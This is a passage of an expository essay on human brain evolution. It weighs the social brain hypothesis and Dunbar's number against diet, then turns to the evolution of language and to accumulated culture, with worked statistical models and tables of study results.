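The demand could keep rising because people choose their partners. Once much of a group's food comes from joint work, someone who cooperates badly goes hungry, and the standard rises as others improve. In some simulations, however, cooperation reduces the need for a large brain because individuals can rely on their partners' skills.

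Dunbar and Shultz object that all monkey and ape societies are already cooperative, and that an explanation for a single species should be a last resort. They accept that shared intentionality may explain how humans came to manage much larger societies. Their objection is reasonable against a general theory of primate brains, but hominins are one lineage and may have had their own cause. But a cause unique to humans is hard to test, because comparisons between living species can't reveal its effect and bones don't show when hominins began to share goals.

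### From the neocortex to 150 people

The best-known evidence for the social view is a correlation that Dunbar published in 1992. He compared the average group size of different primates with their neocortex ratio, which is the volume of the neocortex divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. Primates with a higher ratio lived in larger groups. The ratio did not correlate with the percentage of fruit in their diet.

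Dunbar then extended the fitted line to humans. In his 1993 version, with *N* for group size and *C* for neocortex ratio, the line is

log₁₀ *N* = 0.093 + 3.389 log₁₀ *C*

The human ratio is about 4.1, which gives log₁₀ *N* = 2.17, or a predicted group size of 148. This is usually rounded to 150 and called Dunbar's number. *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* gives Dunbar's 95% interval as 100 to 230.

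A small error in the ratio greatly changes this prediction. Raising *C* by 10% raises *N* by 38%, since 1.1^3.389 is about 1.38. The human ratio is also higher than any other primate's, so the prediction depends on the line continuing beyond the data.

Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021) repeated the extrapolation in *'Dunbar's number' deconstructed* with neocortex measurements from 71 species. They used two kinds of statistical model that allow for shared ancestry, because closely related species inherit similarities and so are not independent evidence.

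| Analysis | Predicted human group size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dunbar's original | 148 | 100 to 230 |
| Bayesian, neocortex ratio | 109 | 5 to 520 |
| Bayesian, neocortex and rest of brain as separate predictors | 69 | 4 to 292 |
| Least squares, neocortex ratio | 42 | 5 to 336 |
| Least squares, neocortex and rest of brain as separate predictors | 16 | 2 to 128 |

Lindenfors and colleagues consider 69 the best of the four estimates, but its interval runs from the size of a small family to that of a large village. They reasonably conclude that nobody can derive a human limit this way.

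Counts of people's actual relationships give Dunbar better support. *Structure and function in human and primate social networks* lists estimates from phone records, Christmas card lists, wedding invitations and other sources that average about 154. The estimate depends on what counts as a relationship, though, and other researchers have obtained very different numbers. Even if 150 is right for people today, it doesn't show that growing groups enlarged hominin brains.

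### Diet as a rival explanation

In *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, Alex DeCasien recalls noticing as a doctoral student that two earlier studies had conflicting results. One found the largest brains in monogamous primates, and the other found them in species where several males and several females mate with one another. The researchers in both cases claimed support for the social brain hypothesis.

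DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017), in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, retested the link between social life and brain size with a much larger sample. They used 144 species, while Dunbar's 1992 study used 38 genera, according to a list in Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*. After allowing for body size and ancestry, DeCasien and colleagues found that fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters. Several measures of social life, including group size and mating system, did not predict brain size.

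This result does not show whether diet drove the evolution of brain size or constrained it. Ripe fruit is scattered, seasonal and often inside a tough skin, so finding and opening it may reward memory and skill. Fruit also provides more usable energy than leaves. DeCasien thinks foraging, social structure and cognitive ability probably evolved together, according to the World Economic Forum's *Forget social lives, our brain size could all be down to diet* (2017).

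The choice of behavioural data can also change which traits appear linked to brain size. Powell, Isler and Barton (2017), in *Re-evaluating the link between brain size and behavioural ecology in primates*, ran the same analysis on two collections of behavioural data, using the same skull measurements. In one collection, species with larger brains had larger home ranges and were more often active by day. In the other, only home range was significant. When they restricted both collections to the same species, diet was significant in one and home range in the other.

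Home range appeared in all seven of the best-fitting models for the full collections, and group size appeared in two. Group size became important only when Powell and colleagues limited the analysis to species whose brains Heinz Stephan and colleagues had measured in a 1981 study. Much of the earlier evidence for the social brain hypothesis came from that sample.

This instability is unsurprising because behaviour varies so much within species. Groups in a single population of yellow baboons ranged from 8 to 44 animals, yet a comparative study has to give each species one number. The effects are also small. Body mass alone explained 77% of the variation in brain size in one collection and 73% in the other, and adding all five behavioural variables raised these figures to only 80% and 75%.

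Other studies have found a role for both diet and social life. Grabowski and colleagues used a model in which brains take time to adapt to a new way of life, whereas the usual method assumes that they adapt at once. In 128 species, diet, mating system and group size together explained 31% of the variation in brain size that body mass did not explain. Species with more complex social systems tended to have larger brains, while leaf-eaters tended to have smaller ones, perhaps because digesting leaves takes a lot of energy. *Why big brains?* found that all of its best models for primates included diet, but it also found some support for two measures of sociality.

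The results also depend on how brain size is measured. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* (Shultz and Dunbar, 2022) reviewed 44 published analyses and found that social life was associated with absolute brain volume and neocortex size, while diet was associated with brain size relative to the body. DeCasien's and Powell's teams both studied whole brains and adjusted for body size, which may have favoured diet. But Powell and colleagues think the choice of species explains at least part of the disagreement, because group size mattered in the Stephan sample even when they used whole-brain measurements.

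### Dunbar and Shultz's reply

Dunbar and Shultz accept that diet is linked to brain size but treat it as a constraint. In their account, predation favours larger groups, larger groups favour larger brains, and larger brains need richer food. A species may then need fruit to evolve a larger brain, even though fruit is not why the larger brain is useful. In *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, Dunbar (2026) complains that two studies reporting no link between brain size and group size had tested constraints without realising it.

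An ordinary regression could mislead in such a case. Suppose that group size affects brain size, with a correlation of 0.5, and that brain size affects diet, with a correlation of 0.7. If group size and diet have no other connection, they correlate at 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. When we use both to predict brain size, the standardised coefficient for group size is (0.5 − 0.7 × 0.35) / (1 − 0.35²), or 0.29, and the coefficient for diet is 0.60. Diet looks about twice as important as group size, although it has no effect on brain size.

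The example shows only that Dunbar and Shultz could be right. Powell and colleagues answer that if diet mattered because it supplied the energy, it should correlate with brain size more strongly than home range does, but they did not find a stronger correlation.

Dunbar's 2026 study approaches the dispute by revisiting an idea some biologists held, that when a species evolves a larger body, its brain takes time to catch up. Robert Deaner and Charles Nunn tested this in 1999 by comparing pairs of primate species. If brains lag, pairs that separated longer ago should show more brain growth for a given difference in body size, but Deaner and Nunn found no such pattern. Dunbar reanalysed their pairs with newer genetic dates and found a correlation of 0.445 between time since separation and relative brain size. In monkeys and apes, brains often grew beyond the size expected for the body.

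In the same pairs, the species with the relatively larger brain tended to live in larger groups, with a correlation of 0.612, and to eat more fruit, with a correlation of 0.415. Dunbar concludes that monkeys and apes needed to eat more fruit to support substantial brain growth, but the evidence for this is modest. A correlation of 0.415 accounts for about 17% of the variation. His p-value of 0.022 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give 0.044. When he compared pairs with more brain than expected against pairs with less, the difference in fruit-eating was significant only after he left out the lemurs and their relatives.

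Dunbar used the Stephan brain measurements to match the earlier study, so his result on group size is not an independent answer to Powell and colleagues. He also sorted the pairs into clusters by their distance from a fitted line, then fitted a new line to each cluster. He reports that this gave much stronger correlations between relative brain size and time since separation, averaging 0.93. But points sorted this way tend to lie along lines parallel to the original line even if the clusters have no biological meaning, so these correlations add little evidence.

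### Which came first

Even a well-established correlation between group size and brain size among living species would not show what caused it, because the same pattern could have arisen in several ways. Living in larger groups could have favoured larger brains, either because animals had more relationships to manage or because they had more individuals to learn from. Alternatively, larger brains could have evolved first for finding food, then allowed animals to live in larger groups. Rich patches of food could also have supported both large groups and large brains.

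Dunbar tries to separate them with path analysis, which compares possible chains of cause and effect. Of the six chains he tested, only the one from group size to brain size to body size was statistically significant. But the researcher has to propose the chains first, and Powell and colleagues point out that path analysis cannot be used to discover causes from correlations. The chain Dunbar favours also fits awkwardly with his paper's evidence that bodies changed before brains. In Shultz and Dunbar's path analysis, neocortex size predicted group size. Group size and brain size could each affect the other, since an animal's brain may limit how large a group it can manage, while the need for larger groups may select for a larger brain.

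Researchers can also use family trees of species to estimate which trait changed first. Dunbar and Shultz warn that this works only if enough time passed between the changes, and brain size and group size may have evolved too close together in time. Brain scans also leave the order unclear. People and macaques with more companions have larger volumes in some brain regions, but using those regions more may have enlarged them.

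Dated hominin fossils show when brains grew. Dunbar finds that australopithecine brains were about as large as he would expect from other primates, and that relative brain size rose steeply after about 2.5 million years ago, as early *Homo* moved into open country with more predators. But skulls don't show how many hominins lived together, and estimating group size from brain size cannot test whether group living enlarged the brain. Predators are also a less obvious cause of the second phase of growth, which began about 700,000 years ago, shortly before the date Dunbar gives for active hunting. Rivalry among hominins or a growing dependence on cooperation would fit that phase better, but if either formed a feedback loop, something must have held it back during the preceding 800,000 years, when brains barely grew.

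## The case that language made the difference

Hominins who hunted together or shared food would have done both better if they could tell one another where the game was and who had kept meat back. On the language view, this ability sets humans apart more than any other, because it lets one person use what another has seen, remembered or worked out. Language could help explain why brains grew, if it made a larger brain more useful, or why human ability came to exceed that of other animals by so much, if it let people do more with the brains they already had. The first explanation requires language, or something like it, to be very old, but its age is hard to establish because speech leaves no fossils.

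### What language adds to signalling

Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. A vervet that sees a leopard can warn the others, but it has no call for a leopard it saw yesterday or for asking whether the leopard has gone. People spend much of their time talking about things that are out of sight, in the past or future, or imaginary.

People also combine words into messages that nobody has used before. Pinker (2010) estimates in *The Cognitive Niche* that a speaker has about ten choices at each position in a sentence, which gives 10^20 possible sentences of twenty words. A listener can understand nearly any of them on first hearing.

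This lets people teach a skill in few words. Pinker quotes the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon on how the Yanomamö, a people of the Amazon, hunt armadillos. They recognise an occupied burrow by a cloud of insects found nowhere else. They burn crust from old termite nests at the entrance, seal any other holes that smoke comes out of, and listen at the ground for the animal before digging. On one hunt, after the men had dug several holes without success, one of them pushed a knotted vine into the burrow and twirled it so that the others could hear where to dig. A novice who learned only by watching might need to see many hunts, and might never work out why termite crust is better than wood, but a few sentences could explain most of it.

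Talking also lets people coordinate with little effort. A monkey grooms one ally at a time, while a speaker can make a plan with a dozen people at once and keep working. But lying is also easy, so listeners benefit only if they can usually trust the speaker or check what they hear. Language is therefore most useful in groups that already cooperate fairly well.

### When combining signals pays

Suppose a group wants to talk about 20 kinds of animal, each of which can do 20 things. If each event has its own signal, everyone has to learn 20 × 20 = 400 signals. With a noun for each animal and a verb for each action, they can express the same 400 messages with 20 + 20 = 40 words. One more noun adds 20 messages, while a group without grammar would have to learn 20 new signals to say the same things.

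Nowak, Plotkin and Jansen (2000), in *The evolution of syntactic communication*, asked when natural selection would favour combined signals. They modelled the spread of a word rather like that of an infection. If *R* is the average number of people who learn a word from one person who knows it, the word dies out when *R* is below 1. When *R* is above 1, the proportion of people who know the word settles at 1 − 1/*R*.

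People are more likely to learn words they hear often. Suppose that learners pick up 300 messages from each speaker over a lifetime, and that speakers use all 400 messages equally often. A signal for one whole event has *R* = 300/400 = 0.75, so it dies out. But each noun or verb occurs in one message out of 20, so it has *R* = 300/20 = 15, and 14 out of 15 people know it. Two people can exchange a message if both know its noun and verb. The probability of that is (14/15)^4, or 0.76, so on average they can exchange about 300 of the 400 messages. A group without grammar would do best to talk about only 100 events. Each signal would then have *R* = 3, two thirds of the group would know it, and two people could exchange about 44 messages.

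The advantage of combining words disappears when there is little to talk about. Stumpf, in *Language's place in nature*, gives the example of a lion and a zebra that can each run or sleep. Two nouns and two verbs cover all four events, but four signals for whole events would do just as well, and listeners would not have to keep track of how the words fit together. In the model of Nowak and colleagues, selection favours combined signals only when the number of useful messages passes a threshold and each word occurs in enough of them. If each of the 20 animals did only one thing, different from all the others, a group would need 40 words for 20 messages, and 20 signals for whole events would be better.

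A similar argument explains why words consist of smaller sounds. In *Major Transitions in Language Evolution*, Plotkin and Nowak (2001) placed sounds along a line of length 1 and let the similarity between two sounds fall with distance *d* as e^(−α*d*). Because listeners confuse similar sounds, the expected number of messages that get through cannot exceed 1 + α/2 (six if α is 10), however many sounds are added. Stringing sounds together removes this limit, because the number of words that listeners can reliably tell apart can grow exponentially with word length.

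These models compare systems that already work. *Why is combinatorial communication rare in the natural world* (2013) addresses the harder problem of how combined signals could start. An animal gains nothing from a new signal unless others respond to it, and others have no reason to respond to a signal that nobody uses. In the paper's own model, which allows for no communication at all, new signals tend to stand for whole messages. The paper proposes that humans overcame this problem because human communication is ostensive, meaning that people openly show they are trying to convey something. If someone catches your eye, points at the sky and shivers, you will probably work out what they mean even if you have never seen that combination. If this is right, language depended on earlier changes in how hominins understood one another.

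### One late change

The linguist Noam Chomsky and the computer scientist Robert Berwick argue in *Why Only Us* (2016) that the essential part of language is a single operation called Merge, which joins two items into a unit and can then join that unit to something else. "The" and "dog" make "the dog", which can combine with "chased" to make "chased the dog", and so on without limit. The words form a hierarchy as well as a string, which is why "old men and women" can have two meanings.

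Berwick and Chomsky argue that Merge could not have existed in partial form, because an operation either can apply to its own results or cannot. A small genetic change could therefore have produced it in one person, fairly recently. They think people first used Merge for thinking and only later for speaking. On this account, the first person with the mutation would have had nobody to talk to but might still have benefited by planning better than everyone else.

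*The mystery of language evolution* uses archaeological evidence to argue that language appeared late. It holds that we can infer nothing about syntax from stone tools, controlled fire and simple burials, and that the pattern of innovation is more informative. For most of the history of *Homo*, new techniques appeared only sporadically, and signs of modern symbolic activity came well after the first *Homo sapiens*. But if people can make complicated tools without syntax, they can presumably also have syntax without making art that survives.

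Language has intermediate stages even if Merge has none. A speaker who can only put two words together can still say more than one who can't, and a speaker who can nest phrases two levels deep can say more again. Merge might be very old, and the memory and vocabulary needed to make much use of it might have grown gradually. Berwick and Chomsky's argument is therefore stronger as an account of one component of grammar than as evidence of when language began.

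### Gradual selection for communication

In 1990, the psychologists Steven Pinker and Paul Bloom argued the opposite. They reasoned that language has many parts that work together to convey complicated information, and that natural selection acting over many generations is the only process biologists know of that produces such complex adaptations. The early stages would have been useful, since toddlers and tourists can communicate with fragments of grammar.

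Pinker later placed language within a broader theory, using the term "cognitive niche" from John Tooby and Irven DeVore. Plants and animals evolve poisons, armour and speed to avoid being eaten, but these defences change only over generations. People can invent a trap or a way to remove a poison within a lifetime, so the plants and animals they eat cannot keep up. Language makes such inventions more valuable because people can share know-how and still have it. A hunter who explains how to find armadillos loses little and may get a favour in return. Know-how therefore gives people something to trade and a reason to cooperate, and cooperation gives them a reason to talk. Know-how, cooperation and language each make the other two more valuable.

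This could have driven brain growth by degrees, so language need not have appeared at a particular date. The weakness of this explanation is that it seems to apply to almost any clever, sociable animal. Pinker suggests that hominins had a head start because they already had grasping hands and walked upright, but he accepts that researchers can't test this statistically with only one unusual species.

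### Brains that adapted to symbols

In *Why a Brain Capable of Language Evolved Only Once* (1996), the anthropologist Terrence Deacon asks why no other animal has even a simple language, with perhaps ten words and a rule or two for combining them. Plenty of animals can remember ten things, so he concludes that complexity is not the obstacle.

Deacon argues that the hard part of language is symbolic reference. A dog can learn that "walk" goes with an outing, but to understand "uncle" or "seven", a child has to learn how the word relates to other words, and sometimes ignore its more obvious association with whatever is present. He proposes that early hominins struggled to communicate this way with brains no better suited to it than an ape's, and that over two million years selection reshaped the brain by favouring individuals who found it easier.

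Deacon points out that nearly all children learn to talk, unless they have very severe brain damage, and that language is closely tied to the rest of human thought. This is good evidence that selection adapted the brain to language, but not that it took two million years, since selection can work much faster. His account also needs to explain why hominins persisted with language when they found it so hard. It would have to have been valuable even when they used it badly.

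### Several capacities with separate histories

In *What enables human language?*, Arnon, Carmel and colleagues (2025) divide language into capacities that evolved at different times and for different reasons, and reject the search for a single decisive change. They examine three of these capacities: learning new sounds, combining signals systematically, and wanting to share information. Some birds, bats, whales, seals and elephants learn sounds, while other primates do this much less than humans. Songbirds also combine sounds, but they do not have language. Humans may be unusual mainly in having all of these capacities together.

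Arnon and colleagues also argue that genes need not specify all of grammar, because some of it develops as people learn from one another. Deaf children without access to a sign language invent gestures to use at home. Such children in the United States, China, Turkey and Nicaragua all put their gestures in a consistent order, such as "grape" before "eat". In the 1980s, some of these children came together in Nicaragua and began to develop a shared language, which gave them a stable common vocabulary for the first time. The first signers usually showed a ball's path and the way it moved in a single gesture, while later groups tended to use separate signs for "bounce" and "down", which they could recombine.

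Researchers have recreated this process with chains of learners, each learning from the previous one, and gestures became more systematic along the chain. Kirby, in *Learning, Bottlenecks and Infinity*, found something similar in a computer model in which simulated learners started with no language and developed one with combinable parts. A likely reason is that no learner encounters every possible message. Learners have to guess the rest, and a system with regular parts survives their guesses better than a list of unrelated signals.

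Even baboons produced more structured visual patterns when researchers rewarded them for copying one another's. But baboons don't normally copy in this way, and the Nicaraguan children had modern human brains. The experiments therefore support the view that evolution supplied the ability and desire to copy and communicate, while repeated learning supplied much of the structure. This account fits the evidence better than the others, partly because it leaves open which capacity came last and when the combination became language.

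### What population history says about the date

The most widely used argument for dating the origin of language starts with the fact that every human population has it. If the capacity for language had evolved after humans separated into isolated populations, some groups today should lack it or have something quite different. So the capacity must be at least as old as the first separation.

Miyagawa, DeSalle and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population*, collected 15 genetic studies of the earliest known human split, when the ancestors of the Khoisan peoples of southern Africa separated from other humans. They took the median and concluded that the split happened about 135,000 years ago, give or take 20,000. The studies disagree by much more than that, with one putting the split between 53,000 and 187,000 years ago and another between 178,000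 and 206,000.

An older split would strengthen the argument by pushing back the latest possible date for language. *A humanized NOVA1 splicing factor alters mouse vocal communications* (Tajima, Vargas and colleagues, 2025) dates the same separation to roughly 200,000 years ago. The argument's main weakness is its assumption that the groups stayed apart. If they kept interbreeding, a useful variant that arose after the split could have spread to all of them. Even so, the reasoning rules out some very late dates. *What is human language, when did it evolve* notes that people had spread from Africa to other parts of the world by about 70,000 years ago, so it is hard to see how a mutation 40,000 years ago could have given all of them language.

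Miyagawa and colleagues go further and suggest that language triggered the regular use of pigments, beads and engraved patterns from about 100,000 years ago. Their dates give this little support. They estimate that language began at least 135,000 years ago but give no earliest date, so the delay between language and these habits might have been 35,000 years or several hundred thousand.

### FOXP2 and NOVA1

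In 2001, researchers traced a severe speech disorder in a British family to a damaged copy of the gene FOXP2. Half of the family had trouble with the rapid sequences of mouth movements needed for speech. The protein that FOXP2 encodes differs in two places between humans and chimpanzees. In 2002, a study of 20 people found a pattern of genetic variation that suggested selection had spread the human version within the last 200,000 years. Fisher (2019) recalls that FOXP2 became a "poster-child" for genes that might have made us human.

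Later evidence overturned the case for recent selection. Neanderthals and Denisovans, an extinct group related to them, also had both changes, so the changes were probably more than half a million years old. In *No Evidence for Recent Selection at FOXP2 among Diverse Human Populations*, Atkinson, Audesse and colleagues (2018) repeated the original analysis with many more people. They used a statistic that becomes negative when rare variants are unusually common. This happens after selection spreads a gene quickly, but population history can also cause it.

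| People in the sample | Statistic for FOXP2 | Unusual compared with other genes? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | −1.31 | Yes |
| Africans only | −0.57 | No |
| People with ancestry outside Africa only | −0.66 | No |

The signal appeared only when Atkinson and colleagues mixed the two groups in roughly the proportions of the 2002 sample, so the mixing probably caused it. Their test for older selection was inconclusive, so FOXP2 may have helped make speech possible long ago, but researchers cannot use it to date the origin of language.

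FOXP2 isn't a language gene in any simple sense. Birds, fish and mice have versions of it. Young zebra finches learn songs poorly when researchers reduce its activity in part of the brain, and mice with a damaged version have trouble learning skilled movements. *Common Genetic Variants in FOXP2 Are Not Associated with Individual Differences* reports no link between 13 common variants of the gene and language ability in 812 ordinary people.

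NOVA1 is a better candidate for a recent change, because Neanderthals and Denisovans had an older version of the protein that differs from ours by one amino acid. Tajima and colleagues found the modern version in all but six of about 650,000 human sequences. Mice they bred with the modern version made about as many calls as ordinary mice, but the pups made more high-pitched versions of some calls, and the most complex calls of courting males varied more in pitch. Mother mice responded to recordings of the altered pups no differently than to recordings of ordinary pups.

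This shows that the change can affect the brain circuits that control a mouse's voice. But mice are born with most of their calls, while people have to learn words, so we can conclude little about human speech from these results. The evidence that selection favoured the human version is also modest. One test gave a p-value of 0.046, which Tajima and colleagues call only suggestive because they ran several tests, and another gave 0.019. Neither gene supports the idea that a single mutation created language, although a study of two genes could never rule that out.

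### Throats and ears

Fossils offer some evidence about speech. The hyoid is a small bone in the throat that anchors the tongue. In 1983, excavators at Kebara Cave in Israel found the hyoid of a Neanderthal who lived about 60,000 years ago. It looks very much like a modern human's, while the hyoid of a young *Australopithecus* from Ethiopia looks like an ape's. In 2021, Mercedes Conde-Valverde and colleagues estimated Neanderthals' hearing from scans of fossil ears and found that it was sensitive to about the same range of frequencies as ours, including those that carry many consonants.

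Dediu and Levinson (2013), in *On the antiquity of language*, use evidence from fossils, genes, archaeology and linguistics to argue that Neanderthals had something like modern speech and language. They infer that this capacity goes back at least to the ancestor Neanderthals shared with modern humans, about half a million years ago. The fossil anatomy is compatible with this, but it cannot show that anyone used their throat and ears for language. For example, the shape of the hyoid, a bone that supports the tongue, doesn't show how high it sat in the throat or how well the individual controlled their tongue.

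Many of the physical requirements for speech are much older than hominins. Schoenemann, in *Conceptual Complexity and the Brain*, notes that the human larynx is basically like that of other mammals. He also describes an experiment in which macaques heard pairs of syllables along a scale from "ba" to "pa", with equal steps between them. The monkeys noticed a difference most often when the two syllables fell on either side of the boundary that people hear between "ba" and "pa". Deaf people have full languages without speech, so an ape-like throat would not prove that a hominin had no language.

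### Teaching apes to sign

Chimpanzees have little control over their voices, so from the 1960s researchers tried teaching them signs. Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned more than 100 signs. The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped that another, Nim Chimpsky, would learn to make sentences. Nim also learned more than 100 signs and produced thousands of combinations. But when Terrace studied the recordings, he found that Nim's combinations, unlike a child's, did not get longer over time. The longer ones mostly repeated the same signs. Nim had often copied his teacher, and he usually signed to get something.

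Apes understand language better than they produce it. Schoenemann cites double-blind tests in which Kanzi, a bonobo, identified many spoken English words, including words from a speech synthesiser. In a 1993 comparison, Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues gave Kanzi and a two-year-old girl 660 unfamiliar spoken requests, such as to put one object in another. Kanzi carried out 72% correctly and the girl 66%. A sensible guess would often have been enough, because few actions make sense with objects such as a ball and a bowl. Unlike Kanzi, the girl soon went far beyond this level.

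These projects suggest that the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees could probably have learned some words from a patient teacher. Apes that were taught to sign did not need to speak, yet they still did not develop grammar, which suggests that the voice was not the main obstacle. Apes' lack of interest in telling people things may matter as much as any lack of ability. But living apes are not our ancestors. Their line has been evolving separately for as long as ours, and we cannot infer from their performance what *Homo erectus* could do.

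### Whether language came early enough

Hominin brains began their first phase of growth about two million years ago. According to the population argument, humans had the capacity for full language by 135,000 years ago at the latest. By then, brains had been about as large as today's for a long time. If full language appeared only shortly before that date, it caused at most a small part of the growth.

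If Dediu and Levinson are right, language appeared during the second phase of brain growth, which began around 700,000 years ago, and could have contributed to it. Püschel and colleagues found that brains grew fastest in Neanderthals, which would fit this explanation but also others. Even if language appeared half a million years ago, that was too late for it to have contributed to the first phase.

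Full language is a better explanation for the later rise in what people could do. It is hard to imagine anyone organising a city, or passing on medicine or law, without it. Yet people had language for more than 120,000 years before they began to farm, and populations that never took up farming have languages just as complex as those of populations that did. Language probably made the later achievements possible, but something else must explain why they came when and where they did.

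Supporters of an early date reply that hominins could have used a few dozen words or gestures, with little or no grammar, long before anyone spoke in complex sentences. Even with a small vocabulary, hominins with better memories and a better understanding of others would have had an advantage, so its use could have favoured larger brains. Deacon's argument requires only this simple form of language. Schoenemann also argues that language has ancient origins. On his account, larger brains allowed hominins to form more complex concepts, which gave them more to communicate, and grammar developed to express it.

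*Language as a mental capacity* (2026) proposes more specifically that early *Homo erectus* crossed a threshold for symbolic thought about 1.8 million years ago, when brains had reached around 930 grams. Carefully shaped stone hand axes, which required planning in several steps, appeared at about the same time. The paper calls this evidence suggestive rather than conclusive, which seems right. Because the proposed threshold rests partly on brain size, it can't be independent evidence that language made brains grow. The proposal also fits poorly with *Homo naledi*, which lived in southern Africa about 300,000 years ago. The paper gives its brain mass as 538 grams, well below the threshold, but says that it seems to have behaved in fairly complex ways.

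An early, simple language might also help explain the long plateau between the two phases of growth. In the model of Nowak and colleagues, grammar brings no advantage until people have enough different things to say. Hominins could have managed for hundreds of thousands of years with a small set of signals that placed no increasing demands on the brain. Once they had more to talk about, combining words would have become useful, and better memory and faster learning would have become more valuable. This could explain why growth resumed, but there is no direct evidence that hominins used words before then or combined them afterwards.

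## The case that accumulated culture made the difference

Language lets people pass on what they know, and most of what they pass on came from others. On the cultural view, this inheritance is the main source of human power. The view's best-known advocates include Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson, Joseph Henrich, Kevin Laland and Michael Muthukrishna. They argue that people can live almost anywhere because they use solutions that many others found, kept and improved, often without knowing why the solutions work.

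Accumulated knowledge could explain why human ability kept rising after brains stopped growing. It could also help explain why brains grew, if having more to learn made the benefits of a larger brain outweigh its drawbacks.

### Knowledge that nobody could work out alone

Pinker credits human success mainly to reasoning about cause and effect, with help from cooperation and language. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, reply that nobody is clever enough to work out how to live in even one habitat. Their main example is the Central Inuit of Arctic Canada, who made winter clothes from caribou killed in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness. They sewed waterproof boots with needles that left holes narrower than the thread. Having no trees, they burned seal fat in stone lamps with wicks of moss. For bows they had only driftwood, horn and antler, which resist squeezing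 better than stretching, so they lashed a web of sinew to the side of the bow that stretches.

In 1846, ice trapped Sir John Franklin's well-equipped British expedition at King William Island, where the Netsilik Inuit had lived for centuries. When food ran short the men set out on foot, and all of them died. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903 and survived, having learned from the Netsilik how to hunt seals, make skin clothing and drive dog sleds. The two expeditions aren't fully comparable, because Franklin had over a hundred men to feed and Amundsen had six companions. Lead from tinned food may also have weakened Franklin's crew.

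The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland are a better example. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of their older people, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. For about 40 years the group had no kayaks, bows or fish spears. They remembered these tools but couldn't make them, and their numbers fell. Around 1862, Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them how to make the tools again, and the population recovered. Boyd and colleagues point out that the Polar Inuit had strong reasons to reinvent the kayak and were as intelligent as their grandparents.

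Reasoning still matters in the cultural view, because someone has to invent each improvement. But an individual can learn better by copying than by inventing. In 2010, Laland and colleagues reported on a computer tournament with 104 competing strategies for simulated individuals, who could try something new, copy someone else or use what they already knew. The winner learned almost entirely by copying. Copying worked because individuals mostly performed the best behaviour they knew, so anyone who watched them saw behaviour they had already chosen over worse alternatives.

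### Apes and children on the same tests

If people depend on knowledge that is passed down, young children should be unusually good at learning from others even before they are better than apes at anything else. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested this prediction on 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children had been talking for about a year but were years away from school. Each participant spent three to five hours on 16 tasks, some about objects and some about other individuals.

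| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Gesturing to get a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |
| Working out what someone was trying to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |

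Children and chimpanzees scored the same on the physical tasks overall, but children scored about twice as high on the social ones. By far the largest gap was in copying. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans evolved special skills for taking part in culture, and that these skills make the rest of human intelligence possible. They acknowledge that the human speciality could instead be reasoning about things one can't see, including other people's thoughts, since children also did better on several tasks about hidden causes, such as the noise task.

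Part of the contrast may come from the scoring. Participants could succeed by guessing on 90% of the physical tasks but only a third of the social ones. An ape that picks blindly between two cups is right half the time, so guessing raises weak scores and hides differences between species.

Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, object that the groups differed in much more than species. The experimenters tested apes in cages and children outside them. The apes were between 3 and 21 years old. Most importantly, the children had grown up in families where people point at things and show one another how those things work. In an earlier study of pointing, two apes raised among people did about as well as the children, although apes as a whole did worse.

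Cages and age differences should have affected the physical tasks too, yet chimpanzees did about as well as children on those. Upbringing is a more serious problem, because it would mainly affect tasks that depend on human habits. The study is therefore good evidence that two-year-olds learn very well from people, but weaker evidence that they were born with this ability.

### How accurate copying has to be

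Skills face the same threshold as words in the model of Nowak and colleagues, and last only if *R*, the average number of successors per holder, is above 1. If each holder has *n* learners, and each learner succeeds with probability *p*, then

*R* = *n* × *p*

For example, the people of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps. Suppose each arrow-maker has three learners, a learner masters each step 90% of the time, and one bad step ruins the arrow. The probability *p* of learning the whole process is 0.9^14, or 0.23, so *R* is 0.69. A hundred makers would have 69 successors, and after ten generations about two people would still know how to make the arrows. If learners master each step 95% of the time, *p* rises to 0.49 and *R* to 1.46. The skill then spreads until makers start to compete for the same learners.

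This limits how complicated a skill can be. If *q* is the probability of mastering one step, a skill of *L* steps has *R* = *nq*^*L*, which is above 1 only when *L* is less than ln *n* / (−ln *q*). With three learners per holder, the longest skill that can last has 10 steps when *q* is 90%, 21 when it is 95% and 109 when it is 99%. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the limit. Increasing the number of learners from three to nine also doubles it, but the supply of learners is limited, whereas the error rate can keep falling.

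These numbers are only illustrative, because real learners can notice a mistake and try again, and a teacher who can talk can correct them. Still, the numbers show why Laland puts so much weight on transmission fidelity, the share of a skill that is preserved when it is passed on. In a model he published with Hannah Lewis in 2012, small improvements in fidelity were enough to start cumulative culture, while the rate of wholly new inventions had little effect.

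Luck also matters when few people have a skill. In the example with 95% accuracy, a skill known to one person dies out about 26% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a skill known to five. This may be how an epidemic led the Polar Inuit to lose their kayaks.

### How many people it takes

People can also keep a skill but get worse at it. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, modelled what happens when everyone copies the most skilled person available and nearly all the copies are worse than the original. In his model, average skill changes from one generation to the next by

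Δ*z̄* = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

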